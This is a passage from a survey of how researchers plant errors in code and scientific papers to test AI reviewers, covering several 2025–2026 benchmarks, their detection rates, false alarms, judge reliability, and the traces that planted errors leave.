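Annotators planted the "human" bugs in this experiment by making a few small edits to correct programs, whereas the language models' bugs were natural errors made while trying to solve the task. Without the reference bugs, the self-trained model repaired 64% of the annotators' bugs, but only 9% of the errors made by the model it had started from and 13% of those made by a different model. Undoing a small edit to a correct program is presumably easier than fixing an attempt that was wrong from the start.

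Neither experiment trained a critic. In both, the model was given a program already identified as broken, along with tests or error messages showing how, whereas a critic has to notice the bug. The experiments show that models can plant bugs that are useful for training and that these bugs need some connection to real ones, but not that training on them would produce better critics.

### Scoring current code reviewers

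Planted bugs are still an easy way to score an AI code reviewer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 of them. They wrote software that makes small mechanical changes to eight sample programs, such as swapping a comparison or removing a security check. Programmers call each altered version a mutant. The team also tested the models on 50 real pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs in well-known open-source projects.

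The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. None of the other four models scored higher on either set.

Much of the gap probably comes from the test. The median real change was 117 lines long and the median planted one was 5, and F1 fell steeply with length. The answer key for the real changes was also crude. Software marked every passage that a fix had removed or altered as the location of a bug, so ordinary tidying could count as a bug that the model had missed. The pull requests were also fixes, so unless the researchers reversed the changes first, the models were looking for bugs in code that someone had just repaired.

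A second test in the same paper supports this reading. It used 50 other real pull requests and an answer key of 136 comments that people had selected. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.364, more than five times its score with the automatic key but less than half its score on planted bugs. One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which sells code review software, and the models used the company's standard instructions.

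Some planted bugs were also hard to find. Four of the five models found none of the bugs that make a program slow, such as asking a database for 1,000 records one at a time, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. Kumar and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the changed lines often can't tell how much data the program will handle. The models found about 70% of the security flaws, so a test that planted only those would have missed this weakness.

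Planted bugs may also be easier for models to find in hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models missed fewer mutants than real bugs, a result discussed in a later section. Other researchers have built their tests entirely from real bugs, and the table shows their results alongside those for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Bugs in the test | Reviewer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted by software | Claude Haiku 4.5 | F1 of 0.85 |
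| 50 real pull requests, automatic key | Claude Haiku 4.5 | F1 of 0.07 |
| 50 real pull requests, key selected by people | Claude Haiku 4.5 | F1 of 0.36 |
| 584 real defects | Strongest systems tested | Recall of about 33% |
| Issues raised by human reviewers | Four AI review tools | Recall of about 40% |
| Real bugs found before the change was accepted | Agent using Claude Opus 5 | Recall of 79.6% |
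| Real bugs found after the change was accepted | Agent using Claude Opus 5 | Recall of 64.2% |

The 584 defects come from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), in which Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%. The human reviewers' issues come from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review. Some issues that people raise in review aren't bugs, so a tool could miss them and still catch most of the faults that would break a program.

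The last two rows come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which has 1,800 review tasks and counts only an agent's first five comments. The limit stops an agent from scoring well by listing every possible problem, but it doesn't measure how many of the five comments are wrong. The tests use different bugs and models, so the rise from 33% to 80% doesn't measure progress.

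The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because the same agent did both tasks. Bugs found after a change was accepted had already got past whatever review the project did, and the agent found fewer of them too. Some bugs that human reviewers miss are evidently also harder for an AI reviewer to find. Bugs that nobody has found yet may be harder still, and a test built from real bugs can't include them. The agents also did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work, and sometimes trusted a misleading description of what the change did.

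## How many errors planted in scientific papers do AI reviewers find?

In three tests from 2026, the best AI reviewers found 71% to 81% of the errors planted in scientific papers. In a test from 2025, the best one found 39%. The models improved between these tests, but the tests also used different errors, comment limits and rules for what counted as finding an error, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better models.

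### The common design

Most of these tests follow the same steps. The tester takes a real paper, usually with its LaTeX source, and has a language model rewrite a passage to introduce an error. The AI reviewer gets the altered paper as a PDF, and an LLM judge checks its review against the list of planted errors. Almost no step needs a person, so a tester can plant a thousand errors, whereas the *BMJ*'s researchers altered three papers and scored every review by hand.

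An AI reviewer may be a language model given a single instruction, such as "write a referee report". It may also be a larger system that calls one or more models many times, for example once for each passage, and merges their comments.

Testers look for papers that are sound and that the models haven't seen. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used only papers that had passed peer review, because a model would get no credit for reporting a serious error that was already there instead of the planted one. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers posted after the training cutoffs of all their models. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, point out that a reviewer with internet access could still find the original paper and compare it with the altered version.

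### One serious error in each paper

Xi and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Each model then removed the errors it judged too easy, and a fresh copy of the model searched each altered paper for the error. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the copy found. Of the 9,154 errors GPT 5 wrote, 632 (7%) passed all the checks, compared with 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

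Xi and colleagues then kept one error per paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs. They told five models to look for errors rather than review the paper, because Liu and Shah (2023) had found, with 13 altered papers, that GPT-4 did better with that instruction. Each model could return up to ten passages, starting with the most serious. An error counted as found if one of the passages matched text that the error affected.

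| Model | Found with first passage | Found with first three | Found with up to ten | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9% | 19% | 39% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% | 4 |

The models find similar numbers of errors when only three passages from each are counted. The overall gap comes mostly from GPT 5 and DeepSeek's model flagging about nine passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped at four. An editor with time to check only three passages per paper would gain much less from choosing the best model than they might expect from the 39%.

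GPT 5's score also includes errors it planted itself. It found 31% of those, compared with 44% of the errors Gemini planted. The difference could be due to the filter removing errors that GPT 5 could find. But the other four models also did worse on the errors GPT 5 planted, so these may have been subtler.

Teo and colleagues also put a single error in each copy and graded the errors by importance. In their first attempt, a model rewrote randomly chosen paragraphs, sometimes contradicting a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor implementation detail. To separate these cases, they had a model map the links between each paper's claims, evidence and methods. A contradiction of a main claim has distance 0, and a contradiction of evidence two links away has distance 2. They planted one contradiction at each distance, which gave 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences.

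The AI reviewers found fewer contradictions the further these were from a main claim. An editor would want reviewers to catch contradictions of main claims most often, but the pattern may have a simple cause. Authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of one clashes with more of the text.

AI reviewers seem to do badly at finding faulty reasoning. In 2025 Dycke and Gurevych planted logical errors in papers and asked AI reviewers for an ordinary review. According to Xi and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych scored each reviewer by how much its reviews shifted towards the paper's soundness, which doesn't show whether the reviewer had located the error. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted the errors found. Their reviewer, which logs claims to check and open questions as it reads, reported 27% of them, compared with 21% for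 the strongest system they compared it with.

### Errors in eight fields

Nguyen and colleagues planted four kinds of error in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. One model proposed the errors and another discarded any that a reader would take for typos. The two most expensive models tested were run on only 24 of the papers. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab, which Nguyen and colleagues also run as a public website. It reads a paper one passage at a time and checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The table compares GPT-5.5 inside this system with GPT-5.5 given one prompt and the whole paper.

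| Kind of planted error | One prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60% | 70% |
| Small change to an equation | 46% | 47% |
| All | 60% | 72% |

The running summary helped catch errors that a reader can recognise only by remembering an earlier part of the paper, but it made almost no difference for flipped signs and altered subscripts, which a reader can often catch within one equation. Some of the missed equation errors may not have been errors. Most of the seven errors that Nguyen and colleagues judged doubtful or invalid in their hand check were altered numbers or claims about data.

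### Ten errors in each paper

Litvak's first set of errors was useless because the models found them too easily. He made the set harder over several rewrites, partly by deleting sentences the reader needs. The final version has 100 errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers. They come from a list of 62 kinds of error that covers statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisation.

GPT-5.5, set to reason at length before answering, found 71 of the 100 planted errors. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30. The table shows seven of the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking.

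| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Errors found per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The eleven systems rank in the same order by comments written as by planted errors found, except that the top two swap places. Reviewer3 found the fewest planted errors but the most per comment. This shows that the ranking depends heavily on how much each system writes. Errors per comment is not the same as precision, which Litvak didn't measure.

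Nguyen and colleagues saw the same thing with Reviewer3, which found 27% of their planted errors, and another system, 'coarse, which found at most 21%. On most models, 'coarse did worse than a single prompt to the same model. Both systems give authors the five to ten comments they rate as most important. An author might well prefer ten well-chosen comments to seventy, but leaving out trivial comments doesn't raise a recall score.

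Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors between systems. He also didn't check all 100 errors by hand. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. For one of these, he had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, which is a reader's main protection against selective reporting. A later section covers why omissions are hard to detect.

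### Severity, field and instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They used four types of error (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) at three levels of severity. They made three altered copies of each paper, and each copy contained one error of each type. A subtle citation error might change a quoted 14.3% to 16.5%, while a blatant one might turn a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. One blatant number error changed 14 galaxies to 140 in an abstract, although the table still listed 14.

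They tested twelve reviewers. Two small open models fine-tuned for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of the two models came from PaperAudit-Bench, another planted-error benchmark, which Tu and colleagues built from machine-learning papers. The next table gives the average detection rates of the other ten reviewers in astrophysics and nine of them in machine learning.

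| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| General issues | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

Reviewers usually found more blatant errors than subtle ones. The exception in the middle of the last row comes from how Zubeldia and colleagues defined severity. Their subtle general errors are typing mistakes and inconsistent symbols, which are harmless and easy to see, while their clear ones include a method that doesn't match the results. Reviewers would score highly on a test that planted only typing mistakes, but editors barely need that skill.

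Citation errors were the hardest to find, especially in astrophysics, because a reviewer often has to read the cited paper to catch one. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, always downloads some of the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had access to the same papers but never opened one. In machine learning, the leading models found about 58% of citation errors without looking anything up, probably because they had learned more of that literature in training. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers relied on a single pass by Claude to sort the errors into those that needed the cited paper and those that didn't.

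The instructions affected how many errors a model found about as much as the choice of model did. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how, Gemini rose to 37% and Claude to 53%, while GPT-5.5 did not change. Claude Code rose from 29% to 61%. It read the paper and replied when given the short instruction, but wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations when given the long one.

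Skepthical had the highest total in astrophysics, at 71%, against 61% for GPT-5.5 with the long instructions. In machine learning GPT-5.5 led, at 81% against 77%, though that gap could be chance. Zubeldia and colleagues, who built Skepthical, also wrote a 471-word version of the instructions. With it, GPT-5.5 reached 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical. That result removes most of the case for Skepthical on recall. Its remaining advantage is that it raised far fewer false alarms.

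### Pooling several reviewers

An editor could find more errors by combining the comments of several AI reviewers. In Litvak's test, this raised the number found from 71 to 93. Nguyen and colleagues pooled six models inside OpenAIReview and found 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best single model. Litvak also ran the same model three times and found no additional errors, so the gain comes from differences between models.

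However, the models mostly find the same easy errors and miss many of the same others. If the six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test had missed errors independently, only 0.7% of the errors would have been missed by all six, but 17% were. Under the same assumption, about 0.015% of errors would have been missed by all eleven of Litvak's systems, but 7% were.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much pairs of reviewers overlap, using a correlation that is 1 if two reviewers find exactly the same errors and 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts. In astrophysics, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The highest correlation was between the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public tool, and the pooled findings of three models given the one-sentence request. Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions, two of the best reviewers, would be a good pair to combine because their correlation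 was 0.27, and close to zero for number and citation errors.

Pooling systems also produces more comments to read. Litvak's eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates that software could merge, but someone would still have to check the rest. Refine.ink found the most errors that the best single model had missed, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. That may still be cheap for a journal if it catches one serious error, but nobody has counted how many false comments come with it.

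### False alarms on clean copies

Of these tests, only the one by Zubeldia and colleagues gives a false-alarm figure for ordinary research papers without planted errors. They also ran every reviewer on the 30 unaltered papers. A model extracted the definite complaints from each review and left out the hedged ones. The researchers then checked numerical complaints with Python, citation complaints against the cited paper, and general complaints with a panel of three language models. They classified each complaint as a real issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

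For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were false. Skepthical made 3 false complaints out of 106 in astrophysics and 4 out of 99 in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word instructions had matched Skepthical on planted errors, but 17% of its complaints were false in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

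These percentages are false complaints as a share of all complaints, so they can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer false complaints. In machine learning, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, which left authors fewer to answer, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69.

The actual rates of false complaints are probably higher, because the researchers didn't count ambiguous complaints as false. The three judges who assessed general issues also agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, and nobody compared their verdicts with a person's. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module for the mathematics check. If that module misreads an equation while reviewing, it may misread it again while checking and confirm a false complaint. This could make Skepthical look better than it should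 compared with the others.

Visitors to the OpenAIReview website saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, 407 up and 283 down. Nguyen and colleagues had a model sort the downvotes by reason, and it classed 109 as false positives and 49 as trivial. Few users vote, and some presumably vote against correct criticism of their own work, so the votes can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. They do suggest that false positives are the most common complaint.

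### How reliable is the LLM judge?

Deciding whether a comment matches a planted error is easier than deciding whether a complaint about an unaltered paper is true, because the judge is told what the error is. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the three judges had correlations of at least 0.90 with one another. The researchers found no sign that judges favoured reviews from models made by the same company as the judge, which would have inflated some scores.

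Small checks of the panel's verdicts against human judgment are encouraging. A member of Zubeldia's team judged 132 comparisons for a single astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In all five disagreements, the panel counted an error as found and the person did not, so recall on that paper was 35% by the panel's count and 31% by the person's.

Xi and colleagues had pairs of researchers judge whether an AI reviewer had found the planted error in 285 cases. The researchers in a pair disagreed on 32, which shows that this judgment is partly a matter of opinion even for experts. In the other 253, the automatic score wrongly counted six errors as found and one as missed.

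Teo and colleagues used a stricter judge, OpenAI's o3. It almost never credited a reviewer with finding a planted error in a paper that had none, but it recognised only 87% of the planted errors that reviewers had found in a sample. If that rate held throughout the test, a reviewer who found 69% of the contradictions would score about 60%. Litvak discarded earlier versions of his judge that matched comments too crudely, then only spot-checked the one he used.

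A judge's mistakes therefore seem to change a score by a few points, or perhaps by nine or ten if the judge is strict. That can reverse the order of two close competitors, but the prompt has a much larger effect.

### The same model on different tests

Several models appear in more than one of these tests, which gives a rough idea of how much a score depends on the test. The table gives their recall with a simple prompt or, for Litvak's test, his usual prompt.

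| Model | Nguyen and colleagues | Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Litvak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 61% | 64% | 66–71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 37% | 44% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 12% | 11% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 scores about the same on all the tests, but this may be partly luck, because the tests differ in at least four ways that affect other models' scores. Litvak says his results are very similar to those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose best recall was 71.6%. The two studies used different errors, matching rules and instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that AI reviewers find about 70% of errors in general.

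The number of errors planted in a paper varies from one, in the tests by Xi and Teo and their colleagues, to ten, in Litvak's. A reviewer who writes only ten comments can't do well on a paper with ten planted errors and several natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from the other errors in a paper. Reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst other error in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, differences that could be due to chance. But every altered copy had four errors, so they couldn't measure whether reviewers are more or less likely to catch an error when it is the only one.

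The limit on comments matters as much. Xi and colleagues allowed ten passages, and GPT 5 would have scored 9% if they had allowed only one. Litvak set no limit, and GPT-5.5 wrote about 50 to 70 comments per paper.

The matching rules also differ in strictness. Xi and colleagues credit a model for marking the right passage even if its reason is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues require the comment to quote the altered text and explain the planted error. A reviewer of the altered drug manuscript from the first section might find the error, quote the results table and remark that the abstract doesn't match it. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, that reviewer could get no credit because the quotation isn't from the altered text.

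The tests probably differ most in how subtle their errors are. Xi and colleagues discarded the errors that the planting model could find, and Litvak rewrote his until the models missed a good share of them. Both had good reason, since a test that every system passes can't rank them. But the testers partly determined how high the scores would be, so a best score of 39% or 71% reflects how hard they made the errors and reveals little about the share an AI reviewer would catch in a journal's ordinary submissions. A later section covers whether skill on planted errors carries over to natural ones.

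### Comparing AI reviewers with human referees

None of the tests by Xi, Litvak, Nguyen, Zubeldia and their colleagues had human referees review the same altered papers. People only checked whether a planted error was valid or whether a comment matched it, so these tests can't show whether an AI reviewer finds more planted errors than a referee would.

GPT-5.5's 71% is hard to compare with the 29% that the *BMJ*'s referees found in their first paper. The *BMJ* planted major faults in medical trials, and its referees wrote ordinary reports, which they could end after finding a fatal flaw. Litvak's errors were in psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on them. A referee who wrote 50 comments on every manuscript would also find more errors, but editors would probably not want such long reports.

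A fair comparison would give referees and AI reviewers the same altered papers and the same limit on comments, along with clean copies. OpenAI did part of this for code by having its contractors and CriticGPT review the same tampered programs. Doing it for papers would take much more work, because a referee may need several hours for one manuscript. Assigning three referees to each of Zubeldia and colleagues' 90 altered copies would require 270 reports. Using only one altered copy of each paper would require fewer reports, but the results would be less precise.

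## How are planted errors made, and do they leave traces?

Testers make planted errors in at least six ways, from having an expert edit the work to using an AI programmer's accidental mistakes. Programmers did little better than guessing when they had to tell one set of planted bugs from real ones. Planted errors can still distort a score, because some carry traces of editing that let a reviewer locate them without understanding the fault, and some turn out not to be errors.

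### Six recipes

The recipes differ mainly in who decides what kind of error to make and in how the tester knows that the result is one.

| Recipe | Who chooses the kind of error | What shows that it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| An expert edits the work | The expert | The expert's judgement |
| Software makes small mechanical edits | Whoever wrote the list of edits | A failing test |
| A language model inserts an error on request | The model, sometimes within a category drawn at random | A failing test for code, a person or another model for papers |
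| A model inserts an error and a critic must miss it | The model, then the critic's blind spots | The same as above |
| The tester undoes a real past fix | Nobody: the original author slipped | The fix, and tests that fail without it |
| A model writes ordinary code and the tester keeps its mistakes | Nobody: the model slipped | A failing test |

Experts planted the errors in the *BMJ*'s altered papers, the propranolol manuscript and OpenAI's tests. An expert can plant a fault that no software could check, such as a conclusion that the results don't support. But hand-editing is slow, and experts probably plant the faults they already know to look for.

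Software can make simpler errors in bulk. Most mutation tools apply a fixed list of edits and treat them all as equally likely, although people make some mistakes more often than others. Brancas, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?*, collected 7,201 submissions from 265 students learning Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules. They classified the errors in 200 submissions by hand, then built a tool that makes each kind of error about as often as the students did. One common error was leaving out a rule, such as the rule for the empty list in a program that multiplies every number in a list. Without that rule, the program fails when it reaches the end of the list.

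For most kinds of error, the tool's 16,000 mutants matched the students' mix to within two percentage points. The weighting should produce roughly this result, so it matters more whether the students' mix was right. Brancas and colleagues took their 200 submissions from those in which a student had repaired something by changing one part of the program, so the mix leaves out errors that students never fixed and errors that needed changes in several places.

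A language model can make more varied edits than a mutation tool, but it may keep making the same few kinds. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) told an AI agent to break software projects on purpose, and most of the agent's bugs were either faulty bookkeeping or changes to data that another part of the program still needed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model fewer choices. Software randomly picks a category of defect, an operation (insert, delete or replace) and some lines, and the model then changes one of those lines. The tester keeps the edit only if the program now fails its tests.

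Errors made this way are often too easy, so many testers add a filter, as Xi and colleagues did with a fresh copy of the planting model. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* dropped 1,838 of 7,589 programs after at least seven of nine models had repaired them perfectly. A filter changes the mix of errors as well as their difficulty, because the errors that remain are those the filtering models are bad at. Those models will then look worse than they would on an unfiltered test, and a model with different weaknesses may look better by comparison.

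Programmers usually keep every past version of a project, so a tester can also undo an old repair to bring back the original, natural error. Sonwane and colleagues compared their bugs with R2E-Gym, a set built this way, and Basili and Selby did much the same with their database program in the 1980s. The method only works for errors that somebody found and repaired, and a model may have seen the repair in its training data.

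The number of old repairs is also limited. To produce more bugs, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained a small model on 13,407 real repairs in reverse, so that it learned to turn correct code into faulty code and could plant bugs in other projects. In a second version, the trained model only describes the change, and another model, which isn't told that the change will cause a bug, makes it as an ordinary edit.

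The remaining method doesn't ask a model to introduce an error. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) deleted the body of a function, kept its name and description, and had a model rewrite it. One rewritten function no longer handled invalid input when decoding data. Of 21,804 rewritten programs, the team kept 9,459 that ran but failed at least one test.

Sonwane and colleagues' main method is closer to how programmers work. An agent comes up with a new feature and tries to add it to a project without breaking anything else. In one example, adding a token counter broke a test in a seemingly unrelated part of the project. If nothing breaks, the researchers have the agent keep changing the code until something does, so the errors are only partly accidental.

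### Planted errors that turn out not to be errors

A failing test is good evidence that a program is broken, but it doesn't show which edit broke it. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant 364 faults in 22 working machine-learning projects, about 17 in each. An automatic check required each project to crash or get a clearly worse score afterwards. The team then applied each change on its own to the original working version and found that 97 of them (27%) made no real difference to the project's final test score. The projects had still passed the check because of their other faults.

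Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these harmless changes before building the main part of their benchmark. Some of the 97 may still deserve a comment, because a change that is harmless on one dataset can do harm on another.

Many of the faults that looked most realistic were legitimate but poor choices, such as a training setting that lowers the score on one particular data set. A reviewer who can only read the code has little basis for calling such a choice an error, because only running the program shows that it was bad.

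A model may also misunderstand which version is supposed to be faulty. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had a model write pairs of short Java methods, one that crashes with a given type of error and one with the fault repaired. Programs often raise one of these error types on purpose, to reject a bad input. Only 36% of a sample of 150 pairs of this type were valid. Eslamloo and Roy then switched off one automatic check and rewrote the instructions to rule out a mix-up in which the "faulty" method accepts everything and the "repaired" one raises the error. The share of valid pairs rose to 58.7%, but 59 of the 62 invalid pairs still contained the mix-up.

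Giving the model real examples to imitate worked better, and the final collection of 4,275 pairs was made that way. Two people with Java experience still disagreed when they assessed 170 of the generated pairs, with one accepting 57% as valid and the other 28%. They judged whether the repaired method could raise the error anywhere, but a method can still raise the same error for a different reason after one fault is repaired. When three language models judged only whether the repair removed the particular fault, they accepted between 83% and 87%. Whether a planted error counts as valid can therefore depend on how the tester words the question.

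Keeping only the inserted errors that a critic misses makes this problem worse, because a critic can't find an error that isn't there. Suppose that 5 of every 100 inserted errors are invalid, and the critic finds 90% of the valid ones. About 10 valid errors survive the filter along with all 5 invalid ones, so about a third of the test now consists of non-errors. Any hand check of a sample has to come after filtering, since an earlier check would show only about 5% to be invalid.

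Scientific papers have no tests to run, so someone has to read each altered passage and decide whether it contains an error. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a sample of their altered passages.

### Why traces matter

Suppose a language model changes "4 mmHg" to "8 mmHg" in the abstract of the drug manuscript and also makes the sentence a little smoother than the authors' prose. A reviewer could flag the sentence because its style differs from the surrounding text, and would get credit under Xi and colleagues' rule, which requires only identifying the right passage. Noticing such differences doesn't help a reviewer find natural errors, which the authors wrote in the same style as everything else.

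Traces also matter when planted errors are used to train critics. If training rewards a critic for pointing out planted errors, and those errors share some superficial feature, the critic may find it easier to learn that feature than to learn to find faults. This is why OpenAI trained classifiers to look for signs of tampering.

Code comments can contain traces of a planted error, because programmers and models use them to explain what a line is for. Eslamloo and Roy removed every comment from their Java methods, in case one such as "added null check" showed which version had been repaired.

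In BuggyMLE, the comments were more misleading. Claude Opus 5 rated each of the 364 faults from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have introduced it by accident, and the average was 3.4. In one fault with a top rating, the agent had put the switch to training mode before the training loop instead of inside it, so nearly all of the training ran in the wrong mode. Another 21 faults got a 1 because they looked like sabotage. These typically relied on an invented claim about the data, with a confident comment to justify it. A reviewer could catch several of them just by distrusting comments that explain too much.

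An engineer who hadn't seen the ratings looked at 30 of the faults and judged 27 plausible in a real project. This supports the model's ratings, but it is one person's opinion of a small sample, and the 95% interval for the plausible share is about 73% to 98%.

### Can people tell the difference?

Pham and colleagues showed eleven people with Python experience bugs from a pool of 200 real and 200 planted ones, and asked them to label each as real or planted. Of their 377 answers, 55% were correct. They recognised 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the planted ones, mostly because they answered "real" 60% of the time.

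If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the overall score would be about 50% to 60%, so the participants may have had no ability to tell the bugs apart. The true interval is wider, since only eleven people gave all the answers. They saw each bug with its repair, its error log and a short description written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The repair and the log gave them more information than a reviewer has, but the descriptions all came from one model, and this may have hidden differences between the real and planted bugs.

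The participants also knew where each bug was and were judging whether it looked artificial, while a reviewer has to find it among thousands of lines that may be fine. A planted line could look natural once someone points to it and still stand out from the rest of the file.

Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers pairs of bugs, one planted and one real from the same project, and asked which they would be more likely to meet in their work. By majority vote, the engineers chose the planted bug in 55.9% of the pairs, and in 61.2% when the model had first described the change in words. The figure would have been close to 50% if the planted bugs had been indistinguishable from real ones, so the planted bugs looked more typical than the real ones.

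This result is less of a success than it sounds, because the comparison measures how well planted bugs match engineers' idea of a bug, which differs somewhat from what real bugs are like. Real bugs are often strange, and a model trained on thousands of repairs may produce the sort of bug an engineer expects. The comparison is more useful for ranking methods of making bugs. Bugs that a model inserted on request did clearly worse with the engineers than bugs it made by accident while rewriting code.

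### Shortcuts that a machine can use

People may not notice a trace that a simple calculation can detect. Eslamloo and Roy took real Java bugs from public collections and gave two small trained models the faulty and repaired versions of each method in random order. The models correctly classified which version was faulty in 70.4% and 74.8% of cases. Always picking the shorter version would be right in 84.7%.

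The rule works because repairs usually add something, such as a check for a missing value. On the 36 pairs where the repair didn't make the code longer, the two trained models did about as well as chance, so they had probably learned little beyond the same cue. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got more than 94% of those pairs right, so they must have used other information. Eslamloo and Roy caution that this doesn't prove the models understood the faults.

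These were real bugs with real repairs, so the shortcut comes from showing both versions, not from a flaw in the planting. A referee couldn't use it because they see only one version of a manuscript, but a code reviewer sees the old code next to the new. If a tester plants bugs by deleting checks, a reviewer who objects to every deletion will score well.

When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only one version of each method, their accuracy fell to about 69%. They cleared only 41% of the repaired methods, which implies that they flagged about 97% of the faulty ones. Without repaired methods in the test, there would have been no way to see that the models also flagged 59% of those.

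Planted errors modelled on real ones can leak information in another way. Eslamloo and Roy tested simple statistical models on real bugs, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.83 when its training data included planted bugs copied from the patterns of the same real bugs it was tested on. When the researchers kept planted bugs based on the test bugs out of the training data, the trained models scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

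A tester can check for shortcuts by scoring a few crude rules alongside the reviewers, as Eslamloo and Roy recommend. If "pick the shorter version" beats an AI critic, the critic's score is little evidence of understanding. A tester can also use sham edits, in which the same model rewrites passages in the same way but without adding errors. A reviewer who flags sham edits as often as planted errors is reacting to the editing. A tester can't detect this with ordinary clean copies, which haven't been edited.

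### Appearance, frequency and difficulty

"Realistic" can mean that a planted error looks natural, that the test contains each kind of error as often as it occurs naturally, or that the planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. A method of planting errors can achieve one of these without the others.

Sonwane and colleagues' agent introduced bugs while adding features, and their mix of types was close to that of real bugs, according to a model's classification. But the changes that introduced them were much larger than the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, so anyone who compared sizes could easily tell the two sets apart. The agent's changes averaged 4,376 tokens (the units in which models read text) and touched 4.2 files, against 394 tokens and 1.2 files for the repairs.

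Chen and colleagues' bugs differed from real ones in how often each type occurred. Engineers found them more typical than real bugs, but the researchers had deliberately evened out the types of bug in the training data to get more variety. The bugs were also harder to repair, since four AI agents fixed fewer than half of them but about 70% or more of the real ones.

Brancas and colleagues' mutants come closest to the natural frequencies, but individual mutants don't always look like a student's work. When a mutant required new code, such as an extra condition in a rule, another program generated it from the language's grammar. The researchers name this code as one of the main remaining differences from real student errors.

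## Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones, and does skill on one carry over to the other?

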